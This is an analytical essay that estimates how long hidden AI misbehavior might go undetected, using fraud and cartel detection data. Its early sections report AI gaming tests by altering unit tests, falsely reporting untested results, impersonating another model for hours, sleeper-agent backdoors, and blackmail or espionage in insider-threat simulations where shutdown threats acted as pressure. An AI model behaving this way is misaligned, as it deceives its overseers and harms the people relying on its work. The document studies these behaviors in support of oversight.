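# How Long Hidden Misbehavior Lasts Before Detection: Evidence from Fraud and What It Implies for AI

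## What counts as hidden misbehavior, and why compare AI systems with fraudsters?

Hidden misbehavior is rule-breaking that the offender hides from the people who could stop it. Fraud inside companies is a well-studied kind. It often runs for months or years, even though organizations pay for auditors, controls and hotlines to find it. A newer kind involves AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies now let them write code, read mail and handle sensitive records. If an agent hid misbehavior, would the company find out in days, months or years?

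There is no long record of past AI cases to show how long hidden misbehavior lasts before detection. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which compares human and AI insiders at length, says this is because nobody was actively searching. Paul Martin once headed the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. Fraud investigators, by contrast, have searched for decades and recorded how long each scheme ran. Their figures are a sensible place to begin, provided that the terms mean the same thing for fraud and for AI.

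### Terms and a timeline

Misconduct is an act that breaks a law, contract or instruction binding on whoever commits it. Concealment is anything that hides the act from people who would object, such as a forged invoice, a deleted file or a report with something left out. Fraud usually involves both. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 investigated cases, and only 11 percent of them involved no concealment. Offenders created false paper documents in 39 percent of cases and false electronic ones in 28 percent.

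Suppose a bookkeeper's misconduct starts in January, when he begins paying invoices from a company that exists only on paper. The first signal comes in April, when a supplier with no telephone number appears in the ledger, where anyone might notice it. The first accusation comes in October, when a colleague reports the bookkeeper to the head of internal audit. The audit team gets proof in December, when it visits the supplier's address and finds an empty lot. The misconduct ends the following January, when the employer dismisses the bookkeeper and the payments stop.

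The detection lag is the time from the start of misconduct to the moment someone able to act on it learns of it. For the bookkeeper it is nine months, because the head of internal audit, who could act, learned of the misconduct in October. If the colleague had told only a friend, the lag would have continued. The response lag is the time from the first credible accusation to the moment the misconduct stops, which in the bookkeeper's case is three months. A long response lag is in some ways worse than a long detection lag, because somebody had already been told about the misconduct. At Wirecard, a German payments company, about twelve years passed between the first accusation and the company's collapse in 2020.

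The detection channel is the type of person or process that first reveals misconduct. In the bookkeeper's case, it was a tip from a colleague.

Lags describe single cases. For a population of cases, researchers use a hazard rate, which is the chance, per month or year, that ongoing misconduct will end or that someone will discover it. Ending and discovery need separate rates. If investigators discover 10 percent of running frauds each month, about half come to light within seven months, and 28 percent (0.9 to the twelfth power) remain hidden after a year. If another 5 percent stop unnoticed each month because the offender resigns or loses nerve, investigators will eventually catch 10 of every 15 frauds, or two-thirds, and never learn of the rest unless someone goes back through old records.

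That two-thirds is the detection likelihood, the share of all misconduct, known and unknown, that someone catches. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that the actual figure for fraud by large listed companies is about one-third in normal times. AI misbehavior can also stop unnoticed when the task finishes or the developer replaces the model.

### What an AI system might hide

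Concealed AI misbehavior is conduct by an AI system that its developer or user would forbid and that its outputs or reports hide. Three forms matter most.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing what was intended. *AI Deception* (2025), a research survey, gives the example of a coding model that alters the unit tests (small automated checks on a program) so that faulty code passes. The developer sees the tests pass and concludes that the code works.

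False reporting of work is simpler. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of incidents drawn from public sources, includes an AI system that presented win rates and profit figures for a trading strategy it had never tested. In another incident, a user asked an agent built on the Chinese model Kimi to start a different model, Claude Opus. The agent failed to do so, then passed itself off as Opus for seven hours before admitting the substitution. On the timeline, those seven hours are the detection lag, and confession is the channel. The collection also reports deceptions that lasted for months, and it can include only those that somebody noticed.

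A hidden objective is an aim that a system's behavior serves but its outputs do not disclose. The clearest examples are ones that researchers planted. Martin and Mercer describe "sleeper agents", language models trained to start behaving differently on a certain date. Further safety training did not remove all of the deception.

None of these definitions requires an intention to deceive. *AI Deception* offers a formal version in which an output is deceptive when three conditions hold: the recipient forms a belief that differs from the system's own, the recipient acts reasonably on that belief, and the action brings the system an actual or potential gain. This distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model makes confident errors but gains nothing from them. In practice, the survey's test is whether the false output recurs in similar situations and becomes more likely as the gain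 from it grows. The definition still depends on a "belief" inside the system, which no investigator can observe directly. This matters less for measuring detection lag, because an invented test result misleads the user until it is corrected, whatever produced it.

### Two comparisons with fraud

An AI system that hides conduct from its developer resembles an employee who commits occupational fraud, which is fraud by an employee, manager or owner against the organization they work for. ACFE formally defines it as using one's occupation "for personal enrichment" through deliberate misuse of the employer's resources. Personal enrichment has no clear counterpart in a language model, but the rest of the comparison holds fairly well, because in both cases the organization granted the access that the insider misuses.

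A developer that hides a known AI problem resembles a company whose leaders commit corporate fraud, the deception of investors, customers or the state. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (2025), which proposes a framework for auditing such cases, describes a variant in which a company under pressure to meet its targets commits the fraud by deliberately configuring an AI system to deceive users or regulators.

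| | AI system hides conduct from its developer | Developer hides a known problem from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Human counterpart | Occupational fraud | Corporate fraud |
| Who might find out | The developer's staff, monitoring software, users | Employees who speak up, outside evaluators, regulators, journalists |
| What they can examine | Logs, the model's written reasoning, and the model itself, which they can test again and again | What the company publishes, what insiders disclose, what the law compels |
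| Who can stop it | The developer | Regulators, courts, customers, or the developer under pressure |

Access is the main difference. A developer owns the system it is watching, whereas outsiders who watch a developer depend on evidence that the developer controls. Investors in ordinary companies have the same difficulty, and several kinds of watcher have grown up around it:

- An external auditor is an outside firm that a company pays to check its financial statements against evidence such as contracts and confirmations from banks.
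- A securities regulator is a state agency that polices companies whose shares the public can buy. It can demand documents and punish false statements. Germany's is called BaFin.
- A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Exposing a fraud makes the price fall, so the short seller has a reason to pay for an investigation (and also a reason to exaggerate).
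- A whistleblower is someone, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing to a person or body able to act on it, often at the risk of losing a job.

The company under audit pays its auditor, while a short seller profits only if the bad news gets out. Tapestry Networks' *Corporate fraud* (2022), a summary of a discussion among heads of audit committees, reports that the law professor Katja Langenbucher made this point about Wirecard, where journalists, short sellers and whistleblowers raised the alarm but the board, the auditor and the regulator did not. Investors can't short an AI agent, though they can short a listed company that makes one.

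Fraud by staff and fraud by companies overlap in the data. ACFE counts false financial statements as occupational fraud, but they appear in only 6 percent of its cases, while theft or misuse of the employer's assets appears in 90 percent. Its averages therefore reflect dishonest staff much more than dishonest companies, and are a better comparison for misbehavior by an AI system than by its developer.

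### Who has drawn the comparison

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued that companies should treat advanced AI models as insider risks. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reported his reason, which was that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be taken over by an attacker, not that the models are malicious. He proposed handling models as companies already handle powerful employees, by limiting their privileges, logging what they do, and never letting them check their own work. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) led with his point that a company deploying a model should not simply rely on its maker's assurances, which is a worry about developers as much as about models. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025)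 had already warned that some of the AI agents joining a workplace might become double agents.

Economists had a version of the idea much earlier, which they call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent who knows things about the work that the principal cannot see. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared specifying what an AI system should do to writing contracts, which never cover every contingency. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had imagined automated corporations that might one day "take the money and run". The economist Robin Hanson drew on the same literature to reply, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that such fears did not fit what economists know about agency failures.

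Carlier and Davidson took up that dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), posted on the forum LessWrong. They accepted the similarity but concluded that the economists' findings do not transfer easily to AI, partly because the economists' models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extended the framework to AI systems that supervise other AI systems, where the supervised systems may develop goals of their own.

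Security specialists have compared AI systems with insiders such as spies and saboteurs. Martin and Mercer, who first made their case in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, define an insider as a person who abuses an organization's trust in ways that could do damage, and note that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) note that the US government's definition of insider risk already covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it doesn't require malice. They also note that some human insiders hid their actions for decades.

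In a study of AI models as insider threats, the AI company Anthropic put 16 models into simulated companies. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces the study's text. Models from every major developer tested sometimes resorted to acts such as blackmail or corporate espionage when these were necessary to reach their goals. Anthropic thought the exact scenarios were unlikely to occur in the real world.

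*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws most directly on fraud research. It adapts the fraud triangle, a criminological model in which people commit fraud when they are under pressure, have an opportunity, and can rationalize the act. The researchers used threats to an agent's work, such as a scheduled shutdown or the loss of a tool, as the pressure. They wrote 35 office scenarios, each with one threat and one opening for misconduct, and ran ten models 25 times on each. Misconduct rates differed between models by as much as 62 percentage points, which is too wide a spread to describe a typical AI offender. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stayed near zero throughout.

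### An offender without motives or accomplices

The main objection to comparing AI systems with fraudsters is that an AI system is not a person. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) checked a safety argument for a company called RobotCorp against British guidance on human insiders. It notes that if an AI agent has no motivation, the dangers that depend on scheming may never arise. Employers keep staff honest partly through pay and punishment, but *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that to do the same with an AI agent, a supervisor must know what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do.

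Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in their own data. Some models took the harmful action although their written reasoning did not show that they fully understood the situation, so there was nothing to rationalize. The researchers replaced the rationalization side of the triangle with four yes-or-no questions, including whether the model recognized the act as inappropriate. Martin and Mercer urge similar caution about a well-known experiment in which a model traded on an illegal tip and then hid the reason from its manager. They argue that the instructions it received can explain this without any human-like intent to deceive.

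The objection is valid but limited, because a detection lag depends on the traces an act leaves, who is looking and what they can see. Motives matter mainly because they lead people to behave in ways that give them away. Of the offenders in ACFE's data, 84 percent showed at least one behavioral warning sign, and ACFE's list of such signs includes refusing to take vacations and being unusually close to a supplier. The vacation sign doesn't apply to an AI agent. If the agent also has no motives, investigators lose a set of clues, which would make its misconduct harder to find.

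Accomplices seem to have little effect on how long a fraud lasts before detection. In ACFE's cases, the median duration was 12 months both for one perpetrator and for three or more, though the median loss rose from $55,000 to $324,000.

Figures from human fraud can therefore serve as a starting estimate, which we can adjust for each known difference between a bookkeeper and an AI agent. If the chance of detection stays constant over time, a 12-month median means that investigators discover about 6 percent of ongoing cases each month. The median would fall to roughly six months if complete logs of the agent's actions doubled that rate, and rise to two years if the lack of human clues halved it. Both estimates are probably too short, because ACFE's data include only frauds that were caught.

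It isn't even clear whether estimates from fraud should be adjusted up or down overall when applied to AI. RUSI's commentary predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones, since they can absorb more information about how to avoid detection. Martin and Mercer repeat the worry, but also note that a language model, unlike an employee, can be put through any number of automated tests at great speed.

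## How long do frauds last before they are caught?

The 12-month median comes from an online survey that ACFE ran from July to September 2025. It asked ACFE-certified fraud examiners to describe the largest case of occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who the offender was. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402, which came from 143 countries and territories.

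The spread around the median is wide. A third of the frauds were caught within six months, while 5 percent lasted more than five years.

The median fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition of the survey to 16, 14 and then 12 in the next three. It was still 12 in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), which covered 1,921 cases, and in the current edition. Employers may have become faster at finding fraud up to 2022, but each edition draws on a new set of cases, so a change in which examiners answered could also have lowered the median.

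### What makes a fraud last longer

Frauds by more senior people last much longer. The median fraud lasted 8 months when the offender was an ordinary employee, 14 months for a manager and 23 months for an owner or executive. If the chance of discovery is constant within each group, about 8 percent of employees' ongoing frauds are discovered each month, compared with 3 percent of those by owners and executives. Senior people can overrule controls and discourage questions, which probably explains much of the gap, though the survey can't show this directly.

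If frauds last longer because the perpetrator has more authority, a single starting estimate will not suit every AI agent. Twelve months may be too long for an agent that can only draft invoices, much like a clerk, and too short for one that can approve payments and edit the ledger.

Duration also depends on the type of scheme. Financial statement fraud lasted longest, with a median of 24 months, followed by false expense claims at 18 months and billing fraud at 14. Theft of cash on hand had the shortest median, nine months, perhaps because somebody regularly counts the cash. Expense fraud cost the victim only about $1,900 a month, which is easy to overlook. Financial statement fraud involved much more, about $41,700 a month, but it is often committed by the people best placed to notice it.

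Longer frauds cost more. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months, $100,000 for those that lasted seven to 12 months, and $1,115,000 for those that lasted over five years. ACFE estimates that each additional month costs $9,400, but this figure comes from comparing different frauds rather than tracking losses within each one. Owners and executives took about $20,700 a month, compared with $6,300 for employees, and their frauds also lasted longer. Some of the link between duration and loss therefore reflects who committed the fraud.

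### Does the chance of discovery stay the same?

The 6 percent monthly discovery rate, derived from the 12-month median, assumes that a fraud in its fifth year is as likely to be discovered next month as one in its first. ACFE's figures allow a rough check of this assumption. If the rate is constant, half of the remaining frauds are discovered each year, so the share still hidden after *t* months is 0.5 to the power *t*/12. At that rate, 29 percent of frauds would be discovered within six months, and about 3 percent would still be hidden after five years.

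The survey shows 33 percent and 5 percent. A constant rate is a fair approximation, but it predicts too few frauds at both ends.

A mixture of easy and hard cases would produce this pattern. Suppose that half of all frauds are easy to find and last a median of six months, while the other half are hard to find and last a median of 18 months. Each kind has a constant hazard rate, about 11 percent a month for the easy cases and 4 percent for the hard ones. The last column of the table shows the result.

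| Time before detection | ACFE's cases | One constant rate | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | 29% | 35% |
| 7–12 months | 23% | 21% | 21% |
| 13–24 months | 22% | 25% | 21% |
| 25–36 months | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| 37–60 months | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Over 60 months | 5% | 3% | 5% |

In the mixture, the overall rate of discovery falls over time even though no individual fraud becomes harder to find. The easy cases are found first, so after two years about 86 percent of the frauds still hidden are hard cases, and the overall rate has dropped from about 7 percent a month to just under 5 percent. The median time left before discovery is about ten months for a new fraud but about 15 months for one that has already lasted two years. If hidden AI misbehavior also comes in easy and hard kinds, a problem that has gone unnoticed for two years is likely to stay hidden longer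 from then on than a new one would.

The medians of six and 18 months are only illustrative, and other pairs would fit about as well. The differences by rank and scheme type make some kind of mixture plausible. Offenders might also get better at hiding a fraud over time, which would produce a similar pattern.

Rounding may also explain part of the mismatch. In ACFE's data, 56 percent of cases lasted 12 months or less, and the median was 12 months. At least 6 percent of cases must therefore have been recorded as lasting exactly 12 months, which suggests that many examiners rounded to the nearest year.

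### Longer-lived misconduct: false accounts and cartels

For fraud by a company's leaders, the best records come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined 347 companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud in notices published from 1998 to 2007. In 89 percent of the cases, the SEC named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both. The median fraud period was 24 months and the average was 31.4 months. An earlier study in the same series, covering 1987 to 1997, found a median of 21 months and an average of 23.7 months.

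Black, Nilsson and colleagues studied a narrower set of 191 SEC cases in *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation* (2018). They excluded misstatements that began after 2006 because some of those might not have been detected yet. The median misstatement lasted six quarters, or 18 months, and the average was 7.5 quarters. The longest lasted 31 quarters, or nearly eight years.

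These figures suggest a starting estimate of 18 to 24 months before an AI developer that hides a known problem is caught, compared with perhaps 12 months for a misbehaving AI agent. The estimate would be higher for a large developer if AI companies follow the pattern in the SEC cases. Black and colleagues estimated that frauds in their sixth quarter ended at a rate of 15 percent per quarter at a company with about $43 million in assets, but 12.3 percent at one with about $2.27 billion. Large companies may give managers more places to hide things, even though they attract more scrutiny.

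Planning also seems to help frauds last longer. Of the 191 cases, 57 percent began with the accounts for the first quarter of the financial year, which gave managers the most time to prepare for the annual audit. Those frauds lasted over five quarters longer than the others. Misstatements that affected more parts of the accounts also tended to last longer.

Black and colleagues found that a misstatement becomes more likely to end the longer it has run, which appears to conflict with the idea that frauds are a mixture of easy and hard cases. They suggest that inconsistencies may become easier to spot as false statements accumulate. Both can be true, because their model allows for unobserved differences between companies. Each fraud could become more likely to be discovered as it ages while the overall rate of discovery still fell, as long as the easiest cases dropped out early enough. Their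 hazard rate also measures when a misstatement ends, which can happen because managers stop voluntarily rather than because they are caught.

Cartels last even longer. A cartel is a group of competing companies that agree to fix prices or divide up a market, usually in secret where the law forbids it. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, report that most studies put the average duration of discovered cartels at five to seven years. Part of the gap between this average and ACFE's 12-month median arises because a few very long cases raise an average much more than a median. With a constant hazard rate, a 12-month median corresponds to an average of about 17 months, which would mean discovered cartels last roughly three and a half to five times as long as the frauds in ACFE's survey.

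Individual cases vary widely around the averages. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) covers 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s. Many lasted only one year, and about twice as many lasted between four and six years. A cartel in aluminum phosphide lasted from January to November 1990 and collapsed because a major producer refused to raise its prices. Another, in sorbates (food preservatives), lasted from 1979 to 1997.

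The pattern in Brazil is similar. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* covers all 120 cartels that the Brazilian competition authority punished between 1999 and 2022. The cartels lasted four years on average, but about a fifth lasted less than three months, and the longest, including one in cement, lasted around 20 years.

### Why the figures disagree

The datasets measure different periods. ACFE reports how long a fraud lasted before detection, which is close to a detection lag. The SEC studies cover the time from the first false financial statement to the last, and a company may stop issuing false statements well before anyone discovers them. Official action can come much later. Beasley and colleagues read notices published up to the end of 2007, but only 61 of their 347 companies had issued false statements for any period after 2002.

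Cartel durations are an even poorer measure of detection lag, because a cartel can end long before anyone discovers it. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, distinguish "death by antitrust" from natural death, which happens when members cheat, quarrel or face new competitors. If a cartel collapses after two years but is discovered only in the sixth year after it formed, its recorded duration is still two years.

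Start dates for cartels are also uncertain. According to Harrington and Wei, the official start date is usually either the earliest date for which there is evidence or one that the companies negotiated with the authority. The true start is probably earlier, which would make the recorded durations too short.

Many cartels break down and form again, so researchers must decide whether to count one long cartel or two short ones. In Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 comparison, the lowest average duration, 3.7 years, came from a study that started a new count whenever a cartel restructured after gaining or losing an important member. The highest, ten years, came from Japanese export cartels that were legal and actively supported by the state. Those cartels had much less reason to hide, so their average is weak evidence of how long cartels can stay hidden.

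The cases also differ in size. The median misstatement was $1 million in ACFE's financial statement frauds and about $12 million in the SEC cases that Beasley and colleagues studied, but the median duration was 24 months in both. This gives some support to two years as a reasonable figure for false accounts, although the two studies define the period differently.

Finally, the sources differ in who chooses the cases. The SEC has limited resources and may favor cases it expects to win. Beasley and colleagues warn that it also sometimes conducts sweeps of particular industries, which can skew the sample. ACFE relies on examiners who volunteer, and it asks each of them for their largest case. Larger losses go with longer durations, so the survey probably overstates how long a typical detected fraud lasts. In the 2026 survey, 29 percent of examiners had investigated more than 20 cases in the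 previous two years, and their largest case may be far from typical.

ACFE's survey leaves out undiscovered frauds and those whose investigators never identified a suspect. The true median would be more than 12 months if most of these missing frauds were well hidden and long-running, and less if most were small thefts that stopped after a few weeks.

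## How much misconduct is never caught, and how does that change the estimate?

The figures so far for fraud and illegal cartels all come from detected cases. If undetected cases differ, treating the detected ones as representative creates selection bias. To correct for it, we need to know how many cases go undetected and whether they last longer or shorter than detected ones. The collapse of an accounting firm gave economists an unusual chance to estimate how many go undetected.

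### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Arthur Andersen was one of the five big firms that audited most large American companies. Its clients included Enron, an energy company that acknowledged an SEC inquiry in October 2001 and turned out to have committed an enormous accounting fraud. Suspicion soon spread to Andersen's other clients, which had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for trouble in the accounts they were taking over, and journalists and short sellers were also searching for frauds like Enron's.

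Dyck, Morse and Zingales treated these events as a natural experiment, in which an outside event affects one group and leaves a similar group mostly alone. They compared 353 companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that it had not, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The managers responsible could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny when they started, so it could not have deterred them.

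The calculation rests on an identity from probability theory:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud)

If 2 percent of companies commit fraud and get caught, and the detection likelihood is 50 percent, then 4 percent of companies commit fraud. Researchers can count the caught cases, but they can't observe the detection likelihood directly. Dyck and colleagues obtained it from two assumptions:

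- Before Andersen's collapse, fraud was equally common among its clients and other companies.
- After the collapse, the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients.

If both hold, the rate of exposed fraud among former Andersen clients is the true rate of fraud everywhere. Dividing the exposed rate at other companies by that true rate gives the share of fraud that normal scrutiny catches.

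The researchers did this for four measures of misconduct. A restatement is a company's correction of its published accounts, and a class action is a lawsuit on behalf of many shareholders. For each measure, the paper reports the total number of cases and the ratio, which together give the number of cases in each group.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection likelihood |
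|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud revealed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement notices | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The assumption that scrutiny exposed everything is most plausible for auditor-revealed fraud and restatements, because new auditors examine accounts. It is less plausible for class actions, which also cover matters that an auditor might never see. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that its revenue depended on price fixing. The best estimate therefore pools only the first two measures, which gives a detection likelihood of 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45.

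In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were engaged in alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by a detection likelihood of 0.33 gives the paper's main estimate that about 10 percent of large American companies commit securities fraud in any year, with an interval of 7 to 14 percent. Using the detection likelihood for class actions, 0.47, would lower the estimate to about 7 percent.

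### Is one-third a reliable figure?

The researchers tested the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than others by comparing the two groups in 1998–2000. On most measures, Andersen's clients looked the same or slightly better. Andersen's clients had more restatements, 16.4 percent against 13.7 percent, but chance could explain the gap. If the gap was real, the detection likelihood for restatements would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40.

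They also repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. If Andersen's former clients were simply more prone to fraud, they should have kept being caught more often than other companies. The ratios for restatements and SEC notices were close to one, which suggests that the former clients were not more prone to fraud. The ratio for class actions was 0.63, but it rested on only 53 cases and was not statistically different from one. If scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, other companies should have caught up after 2003, but there was little sign of that.

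A bigger weakness is that the 0.29 figure is based on only seven auditor-revealed frauds at former Andersen clients. It doubled to 0.59 when the researchers left out communications and transport companies, while the figure for restatements barely changed. The pooled estimate of one-third is steadier because it draws on 168 restatements and only 21 auditor-revealed frauds, but this makes it mostly a finding about restatements.

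Some corrected accounts were not fraudulent. Ivanova (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and Elizabeth Holmes may just be the tip*, reported that Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, complained that the paper counts "honest mistakes and differences of opinion about accounting treatment" as fraud. Zingales defended the broad definition as necessary because most American cases settle without a fraud conviction. Legally, all the frauds in the study are only alleged, because no court established an intent to deceive.

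Grundfest's objection also applies to the estimated detection likelihood. Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate as an upper bound because scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably missed some fraud. If that scrutiny exposed only 80 percent of the fraud, the true detection likelihood would be 0.27 rather than 0.33. Enron also made auditors and regulators more alert at other companies, which would make normal detection look better than it was. But a nervous new auditor might have insisted on restating a judgment call that Andersen had reasonably accepted, and counting such restatements as fraud would make the estimated detection likelihood too low. One-third is therefore a reasonable central figure, but not a firm upper limit.

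The figure is also old. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened US rules on company accounts in 2002, and the Andersen experiment can't show whether detection improved afterwards.

### Why a rate of ending is not a rate of discovery

Knowing that two-thirds of frauds escape detection doesn't tell us how long those frauds last. Economists who study cartels have disagreed about which way a sample of caught cases is biased. Some thought that caught cartels must be shorter-lived than the rest because discovery ends them early. Others thought they must be longer-lived because a brief cartel can end before anyone notices it.

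Harrington and Wei examined both views with a model in which new cartels form at a steady rate. Each year an active cartel collapses with probability *k*. If it does not collapse, the authorities discover it with probability *q*, which also ends it. The chance that it survives the year is (1 − *k*)(1 − *q*), so the chance that it ends is *k* + *q* − *kq*. The mean duration is one divided by that chance:

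mean duration = 1 / (*k* + *q* − *kq*)

If every cartel has the same *k* and *q*, there is no bias. Discovery and collapse both cut cartels short, and discovery accounts for the same share of the cartels that end in their first year as of those that end in their tenth. The caught cartels therefore have the same spread of durations as the others.

This result also changes the meaning of a widely quoted statistic. In 1991 Bryant and Eckard used the durations of 184 convicted American cartels to estimate that a cartel had a 13 to 17 percent chance of being caught each year, and other researchers have used that figure to judge whether fines are high enough. But an estimate based on duration measures how often cartels end, *k* + *q* − *kq*, and cannot separate discovery from collapse.

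A 15 percent annual rate of ending could mean that cartels never collapse and the authorities eventually catch them all. The same rate could also mean that the authorities discover 1 percent of surviving cartels a year and eventually catch only about 6 percent, provided that they never discover a cartel after it collapses. Harrington and Wei cite a brief to an American appeals court that relied on such estimates to suggest that more than two-thirds of conspiracies escape detection. The data don't support that or any other share. Harrington acknowledged making a similar mistake in earlier work.

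Finland shows that cartels can end at these rates without any enforcement. Cartels were legal there until the early 1990s, and more than 900 registered voluntarily. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, an existing cartel had an 80 to 90 percent chance of continuing each year, so 10 to 20 percent ended. Harrington and Wei cite a lower figure of 4 percent a year for Finnish manufacturing cartels. Legal cartels are an imperfect guide to secret ones, but even the lower figure suggests that some of the 13 to 17 percent reflects cartels that ended on their own.

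A study from Peru illustrates the same problem. In *Probability of Cartel Detection*, Galano and García Oré (2026) applied Bryant and Eckard's method to 44 cartels that the Peruvian authority had punished. The cartels had lasted 3.5 years on average, which gave an annual detection probability of 25 percent, with a range of 18 to 31 percent. Earlier studies of the United States, the European Union and Spain had found 10 to 23 percent. Galano and García Oré acknowledge that their estimate is an upper bound.

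Their results for different periods show why that caution is needed. The method gave a detection probability of 61 percent under Peru's first competition law and 17 percent under its replacement. Yet no company applied for leniency (reduced punishment in exchange for information) under the first law. The estimate for that law was higher because the cartels punished under it had been shorter, and the method treats a short duration as a sign of quick detection. The 61 percent estimate also had a wide margin of error.

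The distinction matters for punishment. Peru's authority sets fines by dividing a cartel's illegal profit by its probability of detection. It has assumed an average probability of 54 percent, which makes the fine 1.9 times the profit. If the probability were 25 percent, the fine would be four times the profit, and it would be higher if the true probability is lower than that.

### When cases differ

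Real cartels and frauds differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of cartel, one easy to find and one hard to find, and that a cartel of either kind has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year. The authorities have a 30 percent chance each year of discovering an active cartel of the easy kind and a 5 percent chance of discovering an active one of the hard kind. They never discover a cartel that has already collapsed.

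| | Easy to find | Hard to find | All cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending each year | 37% | 14.5% | – |
| Mean duration | 2.7 years | 6.9 years | 4.8 years |
| Share ever caught | 73% | 31% | 52% |

An easy case has a 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.03, or 0.37, chance of ending each year, so it lasts an average of 1 / 0.37, or 2.7, years. The authorities catch it in a given year if it doesn't collapse first and they find it, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.30, or 0.27. Dividing 0.27 by 0.37 gives the 73 percent of easy cases that are ever caught.

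Easy cases make up half of all cartels but 70 percent of the caught ones, so the mean duration among caught cartels is only 4.0 years, against a true mean of 4.8 years. The cartels that escape last 5.7 years on average. Studying only the caught cartels would therefore underestimate the mean duration by nearly a fifth, even if the authorities recorded every date perfectly.

The bias reverses when cases differ in how likely they are to collapse. Suppose instead that half of cartels have a 5 percent annual chance of collapse and half have a 40 percent chance, and that the authorities discover 10 percent of the surviving cartels of each kind every year. The true mean duration is 4.5 years, but the mean among caught cases is 6.1 years. Stable cartels are overrepresented among caught cases because the authorities have more time to find them, while fragile ones usually collapse first.

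Both kinds of variation probably exist, and they partly cancel out. Harrington and Wei fitted their model to 224 American cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985 and were later caught. These had lasted 5.8 years on average. Harrington told Knowledge at Wharton that the average for all cartels, including undiscovered ones, was probably 5.2 to 6.8 years, and that he had expected more bias.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends partly on the researchers' assumptions. They had to choose a mathematical form for how *k* and *q* vary between cartels, and a plausible range for each. Those choices alone kept the bias mostly within about 22 percent in either direction, and the data then narrowed it to about 10 percent. If a small group of cartels were almost impossible to find, the records of caught cartels would contain little evidence of them.

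### Statistical models of uncaught fraud

Events like Andersen's collapse are rare, so other researchers have tried to estimate hidden fraud from ordinary records. Wang's 2013 model uses two linked equations, one for whether a company commits fraud and one for whether a fraud gets caught. Investigators observe only the companies that committed fraud and were caught. To estimate the two equations separately, Wang assumes that some company characteristics affect only the decision to commit fraud and others affect only the chance of being caught.

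The result depends heavily on such assumptions. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, point out that records show only the share of companies that cheat and get caught. If that share is 2 percent, the records fit equally well with 4 percent of companies cheating and half of them getting caught, or 20 percent cheating and a tenth of them getting caught. Hahn and colleagues wrote that one feature of Wang's model "would seem to defy justification", though Wang's model was more accurate than their own method in a simulation where its assumptions held. They prefer to state their beliefs about detection openly and check how the answer changes with them. Dyck and colleagues report that a later version of the Hahn paper estimated that 15 percent of companies commit accounting misconduct of the kind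 the SEC investigates.

*How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) models how a chief executive decides whether to raise the company's share price by misstating its profits, in violation of GAAP, the American accounting rules. The model, fitted to restatements, gives a 14 percent chance of detection over five years, or about 3 percent a year if the chance is constant. That is much lower than the Andersen estimate of one-third, although the two studies define misconduct differently and cover different lengths of time.

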